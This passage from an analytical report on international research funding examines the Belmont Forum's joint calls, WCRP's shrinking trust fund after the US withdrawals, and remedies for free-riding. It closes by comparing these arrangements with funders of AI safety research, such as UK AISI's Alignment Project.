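The evaluators came from Technopolis Group, a consultancy, and Science-Metrix, a firm that measures research through publications. Between September 2019 and August 2020 they conducted 40 interviews, ran two surveys, wrote two case studies and analysed the projects' papers.

Most of the interviewees had a stake in the Forum. Twenty-nine of the 40 came from its secretariat, its members or its partner organisations, and six more had received its money. Of the other five, two worked for Future Earth, which can propose themes for the calls.

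The secretariat sent the survey to grant holders in March 2020, as the pandemic was spreading, and roughly 150 of the addresses no longer worked. The survey drew 237 replies. The evaluators consulted closely with the Forum and removed 99 people who had answered less than half of the questions or had not received funding. That left 138, about one in ten of those the invitation had reached. About half of the 35 members and partners gave usable answers to a separate, shorter survey.

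Science-Metrix analyzed 371 papers from the 2012 to 2014 calls, because papers need several years to gather citations. Few people from those early calls answered the survey, so the survey and the publication counts mostly cover different projects.

In July 2020 the evaluators discussed their preliminary conclusions with the Forum's Steering Committee, which members elect to guide its work between plenaries. Such meetings are common and catch factual errors, but they also let a client comment on its own assessment. The evaluators still criticised the Forum on several points, including its communication with members.

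### Sixteen calls

The Forum opened 16 calls between 2012 and 2019. Researchers submitted 494 full applications, and the funders awarded €154 million to 136 projects. These totals leave out one call, on managing research data, for which the evaluators had no figures. The table shows two very different calls alongside the totals.

| Call | Registrations | Full applications | Projects funded | Share of full applications funded | Awarded (€ million) |
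|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal vulnerability, 2012 | 61 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 10.8 |
| Biodiversity, 2017 | 143 | 135 | 22 | 16% | 27.6 |
| All calls, 2012–19 | 912 (ten calls only) | 494 | 136 | 28% | 154.1 |

The funders supported 11% of the teams that registered for the coastal call and 15% of those that registered for the biodiversity call, so the biodiversity call was slightly easier to win. The coastal call looks much easier if only full applications are counted, because the panel had cut 61 teams to nine before anyone wrote one. In the biodiversity call, almost every team that registered submitted a full application. Across the ten calls with figures for both stages, the funders supported 106 of 912 teams, or 12%, which is a better guide to a team's chances than the 28% in the evaluation's summary table.

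The average project received about €1.1 million. Calls generally ran for four or five years, and each project had teams from at least three countries. Three teams sharing the money equally would each have had around €80,000 a year, probably enough for one junior researcher and some fieldwork. Such a grant is modest by the standards of a large agency but far more than the JCRF could give anyone.

Judging by the titles, the 2015 call on climate predictability and the links between regions was the closest to WCRP's own work. Five agencies awarded €13 million to eight projects, about 8% of the money in all the calls. In Sydney in 2007, scientists had listed decadal and regional prediction among the gaps, so this shared priority did get its own grants, eight years later. Most of the other calls were on subjects such as food, cities, oceans and health, to which physical climate science could contribute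 only a part.

### Papers and policy documents

Vermeer and colleagues found that 157 of the Forum's 371 papers were old enough for a reliable citation count, and that these had received 2.7 times as many citations as the average paper in their subfields. About 40% were among the most cited 10%, compared with 36.5% of papers supported by the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists on excellence alone. However, 10.7% of the ERC's papers were among the most cited 1%, compared with 6.4% of the Forum's.

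Some of this success came from choosing strong applicants. The same researchers' earlier papers had received 2.26 times the average number of citations. The rise to 2.7 may be an effect of the Forum's money, but with only 157 papers the statistical support is weak.

About 73% of the papers had authors in more than one country, compared with 50% of the same researchers' papers from before their awards and 59% of those they published at the same time with other funding. Papers with authors from both richer and poorer countries made up 44%, up from 27%. Since each project had to include researchers from several countries, these figures mostly show that the teams did what the call required. That was not guaranteed, because teams can put foreign partners on a proposal and then do little with them.

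Science-Metrix searched Overton, a database of more than two million policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks, for references to the papers. It limited the comparison to ecology, environmental sciences, and meteorology and atmospheric sciences. In those subfields, policy documents had cited 34.2% of the Forum's papers at least once, compared with 33.1% of the ERC's, 18.6% of NSF's and 20.6% of NERC's. The Forum's lead over the two national agencies was statistically significant, but its lead over the ERC was not.

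The evaluators suggested that the Forum's collaborative model might make policy bodies more likely to use its research. That could be right, but the Forum also chose topics that worried governments and required teams to work with officials and other users, while NSF and NERC fund a great deal of basic research not aimed at policymakers. A fairer test would compare the Forum's papers with those from national programmes with similar topics and requirements. BiodivERsA, the European biodiversity network, comes closer to this. In ecology, policy documents had cited 29.6% of its papers and 36.8% of the Forum's, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap with NSF and NERC comes from working across borders and how much from choosing practical subjects. The ERC's result makes this harder still, because the ERC does not require teams to work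 with users and its papers did as well as the Forum's.

A citation in a policy document can also mean very little. Nearly all the policy citations of the Forum's papers came from scientific reviews by international bodies or advice written by government scientists. Project researchers sometimes help write such reviews. A member of one food security project, for example, was an editor and author of a 2018 global assessment of land degradation. The evaluators warned that the citations were an early step towards policy, not evidence of comprehensive policy change. The Belmont Forum was less careful when it released their report, writing that its projects had "strongly contributed to informed decision making".

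Individual cases are more persuasive, although most come from the teams' own reports. In the calls of 2013 to 2016, 18 of 65 projects reported some effect on policy, often a workshop or advice to officials. A team studying the Blue Nile contributed to the Ethiopian government's decision in 2017 to protect Choke Mountain, though it also credited many years of work by other researchers and local people. A project on Jordan's water supply modelled the country's whole water system, and the water ministry apparently intended to keep using the model for long-term planning. The Belmont Forum's annual report for 2024 describes a project at a Nicaraguan sugar mill where many workers had chronic kidney disease. The team evaluated a programme of rest, shade and water, and found that the workers' kidney function declined less and their productivity improved.

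The Forum had less success with the open data policy it adopted in 2015. The evaluators could confirm that only seven of 75 projects had put data sets online. Some of the projects had started before the policy, and others may have been waiting to publish first. Even so, the result is disappointing, because WCRP depends on countries sharing measurements.

### Would the teams have worked together anyway?

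Of the 131 grant holders who responded, 67% said their current collaboration would have been "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to start without the Forum's money, 17% said "somewhat likely", and 13% said "likely" or "very likely".

A smaller share of respondents, 50%, thought it unlikely that they would have collaborated with the same or similar partners without the Forum, and 19% thought it likely. The difference between 67% and 50% makes sense, because a scientist might easily have found another partner in Japan without starting this particular project. Similarly, 49% thought it unlikely that they would have had access to research funds for the project without the Forum, and 17% thought it likely.

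The scale had no neutral option, and its middle choice was "somewhat likely". If those who chose it are counted with the two more confident groups, 46% of respondents thought they had at least some chance of finding the money elsewhere, and 46% thought the same about finding partners. On that reading, the respondents were split almost evenly.

People who have just won a grant also have reasons to say that it was essential, particularly in a survey from the funder's own secretariat. They may well believe it, but few applicants know what they would have done after a rejection. The best evidence would come from rejected teams, since those that narrowly missed an award probably resemble those that narrowly won one. If the evaluators had been able to trace the unsuccessful teams, they could have counted how many went ahead with national money and how many gave up.

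The survey also covered only the teams, not what the agencies would otherwise have funded. If NSF had not put money into a joint call, it would presumably have given the money to other American researchers, some of them perhaps working on the same subject. The Forum's contribution is therefore only the part of its projects' value that separate national teams could not have produced, such as comparable data from several countries.

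### From €154 million to €302 million

By the end of 2024 the totals had grown to 192 projects and more than €302 million, according to the Belmont Forum. The €302 million isn't directly comparable with the evaluators' €154 million from five years earlier, because the Forum counts money committed and the evaluators counted money awarded.

The chart in the Forum's annual report shows commitments of about €207 million for the calls of 2012 to 2019, a third more than the evaluators' figure for awards. The difference varies widely between calls. The chart shows €20.1 million for the 2013 call on food security, compared with €5.7 million in the evaluation, but its figure for the 2016 call on food, water and energy in cities is lower than the evaluation's. Commitments probably include some pledges that agencies never turned into grants, but that cannot explain why the 2016 call's commitments are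 lower than its awards.

The chart also adds up to only €271 million, for 21 calls. Its figures suggest that the Forum has been slowing down, from about €26 million a year between 2012 and 2019 to about €13 million a year between 2020 and 2024. Even if the missing €31 million all belonged to the later period, the later average would be only €19 million. The two calls of 2020, the first year of the pandemic, came to under €12 million together, and the yearly amounts have been higher since 2022. The chart leaves out three calls that opened in 2024, on cities, Africa and tropical forests, so the recent average may rise once agencies have made those awards.

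### Effects on the rest of agencies' spending

Vermeer and colleagues noted that members were putting more than €20 million a year into new calls, "only a very small part" of global change research worldwide. They gave no worldwide total, but older figures allow a rough comparison. Ignoring inflation and exchange rates, the calls would be about 1% of the $2,114 million of such research that IGFA's survey found in 1995, and about 0.2% of the $10 billion that IOC estimated for climate research in 2007.

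At that size, the calls cannot bring national research into line with international priorities by themselves, but they could still matter a lot if they influenced the other 99%. If agencies moved 1% of the 1995 total towards shared priorities because of what they had learned in the Forum, the effect would be as large as that of all the calls in a typical year, though a shift that small would be almost impossible to detect.

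Some evidence suggests that this happens. Members told the evaluators that the Forum helped them understand how their counterparts worked, "sell (new) ideas at home" and look beyond national interests. The evaluators concluded that these contacts had led agencies to reconsider their activities and align them better. An official who has spent a year designing a call on soils with colleagues from eight countries will probably have better ideas for a national programme on soils. Joint projects can also attract further money. The German team in the Jordan project, for example, received support for a related project in which it trained Jordanian engineers and scientists.

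However, this finding rests on what members' representatives said, and they had chosen to spend their time on the Forum. The evaluators name no national programme that changed as a result when they report the finding. They did ask members a closely related question, whether the Forum had led to "leverage of (national) investments". The survey appendix gives members' views on whether the Forum had built a strong network, but not their answers on leverage.

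Other evidence suggests that the calls mostly add a small separate stream of research. Many members said they had joined because the Forum's objectives already matched the policies of their own country or region. If so, much of the agreement between the calls and national priorities predated the calls. The overlap that members reported between the calls and other programmes is consistent with this. An agency with a biodiversity programme can easily put part of it into a joint call, which gives its researchers foreign partners without changing how much it spends on biodiversity.

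The sums are also small for each agency. The average contribution to a call is €1.2 million over four or five years, or about €270,000 a year. An agency can find that without changing its other plans, which is partly why joint calls are practical. By 2020 some members had joined no more than one call, and some were sending representatives more junior than agency heads to the Forum's plenaries. These representatives can take part in a joint call, but they are less likely to change a national programme.

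The calls' effect on interdisciplinarity seems to have stayed within the Forum's projects. About 26% of the Forum's papers were among the most interdisciplinary tenth in the world. For the same researchers' other papers, the share was 15.6% before their awards and 15.5% afterwards. The share of those other papers with international co-authors rose from 50% to 59%, but international co-authorship has been growing in most of science, and the comparison does not show whether the calls contributed. These figures are about researchers, and agencies may behave differently.

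On balance, the calls seem to have added a small, separate stream of funding rather than broadly redirected national money. They produced good international projects, and the agencies probably learned something from each other. That would be a useful result for a body that costs its members little, but it is less than WCRP or IGFA had hoped.

Each call has a different group of funders, so the Forum could learn more about whether joining a call has a wider effect by comparing agencies that joined with members that did not. If joining the 2014 Arctic call had such an effect, for instance, the agencies that joined should have increased their spending on Arctic research outside the call faster afterwards than the other members did. Agencies that joined were probably more interested in the Arctic to begin with, so the comparison would have to start several years before the call. It would also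 need the details of national grants that IGFA's members once found too much trouble to supply.

In 2019 the Belmont Forum's data management project proposed ways to track a simpler kind of change, progress towards open data. Nearly all of the measures concerned applicants and projects, such as how many teams had put their data in a trustworthy archive. One of two optional measures was the number of member agencies with a formal data policy. This number would be easy to collect, and a rise after 2015 would be some evidence that a jointly agreed rule had spread into national practice, though it would not help much in tracking which subjects agencies fund.

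### Could shared priorities narrow research?

If many funders adopt the same priorities, they may all neglect the same things. Suppose ten agencies each have a 20% chance of supporting an unfashionable idea. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they decide together, it falls to 20%. Real agencies are not independent, because their reviewers read the same journals and go to the same conferences, so the actual drop would be smaller. But a scientist with an odd proposal still benefits from having several places to send it.

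The Forum required projects to include social scientists and users, which suits a study of flood defences much better than an attempt to improve how models represent clouds. WCRP's advisers had found that model development was already short of support, and it could become even harder to fund if agencies moved money from open competitions into calls of this kind. The Forum also tended to choose people who were already successful, as their earlier citations show, and researchers without contacts abroad would find it hard to form a team.

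The calls make up only about 1% of the field, though, so they can do little harm. An agency that puts €1.2 million into a joint call keeps the rest of its budget for whatever its own reviewers prefer, so an unfashionable idea still has nearly all its chances of being funded. The danger would grow only if the calls began to steer national spending more widely. Supporters of closer coordination want that to happen, so they cannot easily dismiss the risk that national priorities will become too similar.

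The Forum has so far avoided the problem of narrowing by covering many themes, including Arctic observing, soils, migration and health, which members propose without any overall plan. Some members told the evaluators that the mission was too broad and that a narrower one would achieve more, while others thought that breadth was necessary to keep such varied agencies involved. But a list of priorities that includes almost everything gives an agency very little reason to change what it funds.

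The evaluators looked for gaps and duplication within the Forum's calls, but saw little problem with overlap between projects, since two teams working on similar questions can check each other's results. They did not examine what agencies had stopped funding to pay for the calls, which is where any narrowing of research would show up first.

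## Who pays the coordinators, and what happens when contributors withdraw

The Belmont Forum relies on modest dues and staff on loan to organise its calls, and WCRP's trust fund, the JCRF, is just as vulnerable to withdrawals. In both cases, a few organisations provide most of the coordination money and can stop when they choose. NSF handled the largest grant that WCRP expected for 2026 and lent staff to the Belmont Forum's secretariat, so the US government put both bodies at risk when it began to pull back from international organisations in 2025.

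### The sponsors' shrinking payments

IOC paid 110,500 francs into the JCRF in both 2015 and 2016, then 29,000 in 2017. By 2020 it was paying about 23,000. Over the same five years, WMO's total contribution, including salaries in Geneva, fell 39%, from 2.04 million francs to 1.25 million. Stammer and Cleugh, who give these figures, estimated that IOC's support had dropped to about 20% of its level in and before the early 2000s, and WMO's to about 30%.

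Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the 2004–05 budget, which assumed about 328,000 francs a year from IOC and 1.95 million from WMO. In 2020, IOC paid only 7% of its budgeted amount and WMO paid 64%. The 20% fits the drop in IOC's payments since 2015 much better. The 30% may exclude salaries, but the paper does not explain it. Both sponsors clearly pay much less than they did, and inflation has made the real fall larger.

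Neither sponsor had left the programme or announced that it would. The payments shrank gradually, and the only sudden drop in the figures was in 2017.

In May 2025 WCRP's scientific committee asked the programme's sponsors about their finances. UNESCO had cut its budget by 30% as a precaution while a major donor country reviewed its support for UN agencies (WCRP, 2025). WMO had made similar cuts. Karen Evans, who heads ocean science at IOC, also worried about the Global Ocean Observing System, a sister programme that relies heavily on the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA.

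### Planning for the loss of half the income

At the same meeting, the secretariat presented two forecasts of the JCRF's income for 2026. The table shows them in thousands of francs.

| Source | Best case | Share | Worst case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Change Research Program | 457 | 48% | 0 | 0% |
| WMO | 320 | 34% | 208 | 55% |
| Contributing countries | 150 | 16% | 150 | 39% |
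| IOC | 23 | 2% | 23 | 6% |
| **Total** | **950** | | **381** | |

The American grant was more than twice what WCRP had expected from the same source in 2022. As the sponsors paid less, the fund had come to depend on one government programme whose support it had to apply for.

The worst case was not especially pessimistic. It assumed that IOC would pay in full, although UNESCO had just cut its budget, and that the contributing countries would pay a total of 150,000 francs. In 2021 those countries had paid only 43% of what the secretariat had forecast. If they had fallen short by as much in 2026, income would have been below 300,000 francs.

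The secretariat had thought WCRP was highly likely to lose the grant. In April 2026 its head, Mike Sparrow, told the committee that WCRP had lost it and that WMO and others were paying less. Because the committee had planned for the worst case, it did not have to change the 2026 budget mid-year. WCRP's groups had also cut their spending plans for 2025, which saved the fund about 189,000 francs.

WCRP estimated that its activities had generally lost around two thirds of their funding. The secretariat gave up training, new equipment, interns and nearly all travel. Most meetings had to be held online, and by April 2026 the oceans project and the energy and water cycle project were both reporting that these worked less well than meeting in person. The oceans project also had trouble paying for staff and found it hard to start new activities without closing existing ones.

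WCRP's training arm, the Academy, received 55,000 francs for its support unit in 2026. The chair of the scientific committee, Tim Naish, had warned that the money could not continue if the fund's position did not improve. The committee also wants a workshop to write the programme's next strategic plan, for the years after 2028, but will hold it only with outside money or help in kind.

### The search for new donors

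The committee decided in May 2025 to set up a fundraising group. Almost a year later, this was still on its list of actions, but Naish had begun talks with the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that mainly supports health research. The secretariat was also talking to the City of London and the UN Environment Programme's finance arm, and was developing a Climate Champions scheme to honour large donors.

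Daniel Kull, who finds outside money for WMO, had told the committee that major foundations can give substantial sums to recipients they already trust. That trust takes time to build. WMO was running 59 projects worth about 135 million francs, with Wellcome among the funders, so WCRP was approaching a foundation that already supported its host. IOC told the committee in April 2026 that it was also looking at private and philanthropic money. Véronique Bouchet, a WMO director, had stressed in 2025 that the sponsors should coordinate their requests to avoid overburdening the same donors.

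WMO's due diligence slows the search further, and many committee members found it too onerous. It applies even if the money goes through a subcontract or an outside institution such as a university. When the committee discussed raising money from financial firms, people asked how WCRP would guard against undue influence. A bank that lends to coastal developers, for example, has an interest in sea level projections. The secretariat agreed to look into a simpler procedure, at least for smaller sums.

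WCRP's pitch to the finance sector concentrates on its global model comparisons and regional projections, which is sensible because investors can see what they would get. At the April 2026 meeting, the group that runs the model comparisons reported that it had raised sponsorship and had a large part in two new EU research projects. The JCRF has little to show a donor except meetings and a small office. The only new JCRF income that WCRP recorded at that meeting came from New Zealand, whose government WCRP had been approaching since at least the previous year.

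### Who pays for the Belmont Forum's secretariat

Members must contribute to the Belmont Forum's secretariat, and the Forum's list for 2016 shows how the rule worked (Belmont Forum, 2015). Among the full members, Brazil's FAPESP and Austria's science ministry were to pay cash, while Australia's CSIRO and China's natural science foundation each offered 0.2 of a full-time post. The Forum listed Canada's NSERC as a partner because it had taken part in a joint call but offered the secretariat nothing. Quebec's research fund, which offered cash but had not joined a call, was also a partner.

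Vermeer and colleagues reported that 19 members each paid €20,000 in annual dues, a total of €380,000. The Forum had 30 members in July 2020, and those that didn't pay could contribute staff time instead. The evaluators put the secretariat's cost at 4–5% of the calls' budgets and advised the Forum to spend about €800,000 a year on it. Dues at the 2020 level would have covered less than half of that, and covering all of it would have required 40 paying members.

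A cost of 4–5% is higher than the 1–2% that IGFA's paper on glue money had estimated for coordinating research programmes, but the Forum's calls are small, and a secretariat needs roughly the same systems and staff whether members put €10 million or €40 million through it. The evaluators still thought the secretariat was understaffed. They listed this as one of two threats to the Forum's future, along with the growing difference in how much members took part.

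Members have since agreed to pay more. According to Belmont Forum's *Join us*, each must now contribute $25,300 a year or the equivalent in kind. Some of the apparent rise from €20,000 may be due to the exchange rate.

Borrowed staff are harder to value than dues, but probably worth more. In 2024 the Belmont Forum named ten people who had joined its secretariat that year. Three came from NSF, two from the research foundation of the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, and one each from French and Kenyan agencies. Of the other three, one was listed as working only for the Forum and two were shared with another organisation. One of the NSF recruits left before the end of the year, as did a longer-serving NSF staff member. An agency that lends three people contributes far more than $25,300, so the secretariat depends on a few members more than a count of those paying equal dues would suggest.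 It also loses experience each time a secondment ends.

The Forum has no legal personality, so another organisation must employ people, hold money and sign contracts for it. Belmont Forum (2017) advertised for a host with a scientific interest in global change, administrative services and rooms for meetings of up to 40 people. The Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (IAI), an intergovernmental body with 19 member countries in the Americas, has been the host since 2018. The secretariat was in Montevideo until 2024 and is now in Panama. Using a host saved the Forum from negotiating a treaty or setting up a company, but it also meant that a government could disrupt the Forum by leaving the IAI.

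### The US withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US departments to begin withdrawing from 66 international bodies and agreements. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, declares it contrary to US interests to belong to, take part in or otherwise support the listed bodies. The list includes the IAI, the IPCC and the UN climate convention, but not WCRP, WMO or the Belmont Forum.

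The order followed a review of US membership of international organisations that Trump requested in February 2025. This was very probably the review that led UNESCO and WMO to cut their budgets before anyone knew its result.

The IAI responded by letter the next day (IAI, 2026). Under its founding agreement, a member must give the Organization of American States six months' written notice before it can leave. The letter mentions a copy of the president's memorandum but no such notice, so the earliest the US could leave was July 2026. The IAI thanked NSF, which had supported the institute financially and had represented the US there since its creation in 1992. It also asked other organisations in the region to consider contributing.

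In August 2026 the Belmont Forum's *Who we are* still gave the IAI's office in Panama as the secretariat's address, so the order had not forced it to move by then. The greater risk is to the help NSF gives the Forum. The memorandum does not forbid NSF from joining a call and paying American scientists, but lending staff to an office that the IAI hosts looks much closer to supporting the IAI, and a cautious official might well refuse. The IAI may also have less to spend on its own work, and hosting another body's staff would be an obvious thing to cut. However, the IAI and the Forum are close, since Anna Stewart Ibarra, the IAI's executive director, was one of the Forum's two co-chairs in 2024.

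The Forum had already started to build a second source of money, the Belmont Forum Foundation, which it conceived in 2025. The foundation is a non-profit that is also meant to develop "blended-finance tools", which usually combine public or charitable money with private investment. By the time the Forum's members met in Bangkok in 2026, it had a US bank account and its first funder, the Avina Foundation, according to Belmont Forum (2026). It was raising money for Indigenous communities, a leadership programme, people in poorer countries, and US researchers who had lost federal funding. Including US researchers was a change for the Forum, which had until then treated a lack of national money mainly as a problem for poorer countries.

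None of the four campaigns raises money for the secretariat. The other new money that the Forum announced in Bangkok was not for the secretariat either. It came from the research fund of the insurer AXA, which joined a call on climate resilience to support participants from outside academia. The three organisations that the members admitted as associates may be useful contacts, but associates by definition do not fund research. The Forum is now better prepared to replace lost grants, but its members still pay for its staff.

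The US will also leave UNESCO, which houses IOC, on 31 December 2026, according to *United States to leave UNESCO by end of 2026*, an announcement from ACA, a European association for academic cooperation. The direct risk to WCRP's fund is small, because IOC pays so little into it. A US withdrawal from WMO, which employs the Geneva staff and holds the fund, would be far more serious.

### Why each country hopes that others will pay

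Economists call it free-riding when a country uses the results of coordination without helping to pay for it. The incentive to do this can be strong.

Suppose that 20 countries benefit equally from coordination, and that every 100,000 francs spent on it produces 1 million francs of benefit in total. A country that pays 100,000 francs gets back only a twentieth of that benefit, or 50,000 francs, so no country will pay if each considers only its own interest. Yet if all 20 paid 100,000 francs, each would get back 1 million. If one large country instead received a quarter of the benefit, it would get back 250,000 francs for every 100,000 it spent. It would gain even if it paid alone, and the smaller countries could leave it to do so.

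This fits quite well with the pattern of a few large payers, such as Germany and the US in the Human Dimensions Programme. It also applies to users other than countries. Kevin Bourne, who works in financial markets, told WCRP's committee in 2025 that investors already use climate projections in their risk and pricing models. They have not needed to pay for the meetings that made the projections comparable.

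Some agencies may have reasons other than free-riding for not contributing. They may doubt that another planning meeting is worth the money, and a payment of a few thousand francs can take a surprising amount of staff time to approve. The US withdrawals also had little to do with free-riding. The president's memorandum rejected the organisations themselves, and the US had been paying a large share of the costs until then. Coordinating bodies therefore need to persuade more beneficiaries to pay and to survive the sudden departure of one that does. Most remedies help with only one of these problems.

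### Comparing the remedies

Fixed dues are the usual answer to free-riding because each member can see that the others are paying. Losing one of 19 equal payers costs the Belmont Forum about 5% of its dues, whereas WCRP lost almost half of the income it had hoped for. Dues work only if non-payers lose something. The Forum can deny them a vote and a seat on its steering committee. But WCRP would damage its own science if it shut out researchers from countries that had not paid, and it wants everyone to use the results.

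WMO, which hosts WCRP, already collects dues from nearly every country. Split equally among the 191 members WMO had in 2018, the lost American grant comes to about 2,400 francs each. But WCRP has no guaranteed share of this money, because WMO's members can choose to spend it on something else, and recently they have. WCRP's sponsors could fix its share for several years at a time, but their governing bodies would then have less choice about where to make cuts. Dues also would not stop a government from deciding to leave, as the US is doing at UNESCO, where member states owe compulsory dues.

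A levy on joint calls would charge agencies according to how much they use the system. At 4%, an agency making the average contribution of €1.2 million to a call would owe €48,000, while one contributing €60,000, the smallest amount in the evaluation, would owe €2,400. Small agencies might find this fairer than flat dues of €20,000. But the income would rise and fall with the calls, and the secretariat's costs would not. A 4% levy would raise the €800,000 that the evaluators recommended if calls totalled €20 million a year, but only €520,000 on the roughly €13 million a year that the Forum's chart shows for 2020–24. Because the pot is virtual, there is no central account from which to take the levy, so every agency would have to make a separate payment, and some may not be allowed to use grant money for that.

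WCRP runs no funding calls, so it could collect a levy only if agencies agreed to set aside a small share of their climate research budgets, as the director of IGBP suggested in 1995. Even 0.01 percent of the $10 billion that IOC estimated for global climate research in 2007 would be $1 million, about as much as WCRP's best case for 2026. But agencies turned down much weaker versions of this idea for more than 20 years, despite the low price.

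Naish has proposed moving WCRP away from year-to-year funding, and multi-year pledges would help most if they ended at different times. If six funders each pledged money for three years and two pledges came up for renewal every year, WCRP would know two thirds of that income a year ahead. Late payments would then do less harm, and the secretariat could send fewer reminders. Governments that vote their budgets annually may only be able to state an intention to pay, but WCRP could still ask voluntary contributors for a year's notice before they stop. WCRP's sponsors must give two years' notice and IAI members six months, while countries that contribute to the JCRF each year do not have to give any.

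Capping any one payer's share directly addresses the danger of losing a large contributor, but it can mean refusing a lot of money. If WCRP had limited the American grant to a quarter of the programme's best-case income, it could have accepted only about 164,000 francs and would have had to refuse 293,000. Few programmes this short of money would do that, and the refusal would not make anyone else pay. The cap could not sensibly apply to WMO, which would still provide almost half of the remaining income.

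WCRP could instead accept the whole grant but spend only the capped amount on regular work and save the rest. One year's savings would cover the capped amount for almost two years after the grant ended. The committee would need discipline to hold back money while its projects were asking for more. Saving the money might also annoy the donor, who presumably wants to see results, and some grants have to be spent by a fixed date.

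WCRP's existing reserve did much the same job in 2026, and it is the only remedy on the list that the programme has tried during a shortfall. The secretariat forecast a reserve of about 700,000 francs at the end of 2025, enough to replace the American grant in full for about a year and a half or to cover the smaller gap in the 2026 budget for about four years. The forecast was shaky, because the same slides also gave about 700,000 francs for the end of 2026, after WCRP had withdrawn 163,000. A reserve brings in no new income, so the committee will face the same cuts once it is spent. It gave WCRP time to look for other donors, but much of the first year passed before the committee set up a group to do so.

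## What this record offers to funders of AI safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Many funders pay for it, and each makes its own funding decisions, as national agencies do with climate research. But most of the grant money seems to come from private donors, and one organisation expects to give more in 2026 than all the other main funders combined.

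### Who pays

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the small grant-making platform Manifund, profiles 13 funders. The table gives the bulletin's figures, many of which are best guesses, in millions of US dollars as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety grants (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
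| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | 8 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **140** |

If these expectations hold, giving will more than triple in a year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million towards SFF's main 2026 round.

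The totals are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so less than that will go to AI. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

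The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on safety research in their own laboratories, which could be a great deal. Companies also support outside research. In October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Government grants look small beside these sums. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, offers up to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. In the United States, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA run AI Forge, which offers university-led projects about $1.5 million for one year.

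### A joint call led by the UK

The closest counterpart to a Belmont Forum call is the Alignment Project. UK AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 to fund research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Its partners now include Canadian and Australian government bodies, the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

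Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. UK AISI then gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who spent about four weeks helping to improve the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the revised proposals. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, a shortlist of 101 and 60 awards. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project.

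The Alignment Project's partners kept their funds separate. Under UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the grant agreement is between the host institution and whichever funders are paying. Only some funders accept applications from companies, and a company may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

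*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four awards by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, all to researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. The money stayed in Canada, much as it would have in a Belmont Forum call. Each project gets $165,000 for a year and may get a second year. Extending all four would bring the total to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would need to add to its $1 million or extend only some of them.

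UK AISI let researchers in any country apply for its own grants. A good team from a country with no paying agency could therefore win one, which rarely happens in the Belmont Forum unless an aid donor joins the call. Open eligibility also makes it less of a problem when one funder runs out of money, because another that can pay the same team can step in.

OpenAI topped up the fund with $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, after reviewers had vetted the proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the money increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. At the average award, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. New money can therefore support many additional projects when someone else has already reviewed the proposals. Other donors might also want to fund some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that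 did not win, which they could do without issuing a call.

The partners depend on UK AISI to run everything, which is a weakness. When it announced the awards, the institute expected to open another round that summer. The programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely without giving a reason, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. WCRP's project offices are vulnerable in the same way.

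A smaller joint call, on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact, closed in August 2026. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, offered up to $10 million between them. The deadline was 9 August on Schmidt's portal but 8 August in two of its partners' announcements.

### Common pots and shared evaluators

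Funders of AI safety research have also set up real common pots, which climate agencies would not do. One, the AI Safety Fund, began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Its backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the industry body Frontier Model Forum, and several philanthropic partners, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

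Pooling the money did not make the AI Safety Fund fast or lasting. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. The announcement came in December 2025, about a year after the calls for proposals, and the change of manager may have caused part of the delay. The fund has announced no grants since, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. It seems to have been a single joint gift from several donors, with no arrangement for refilling it.

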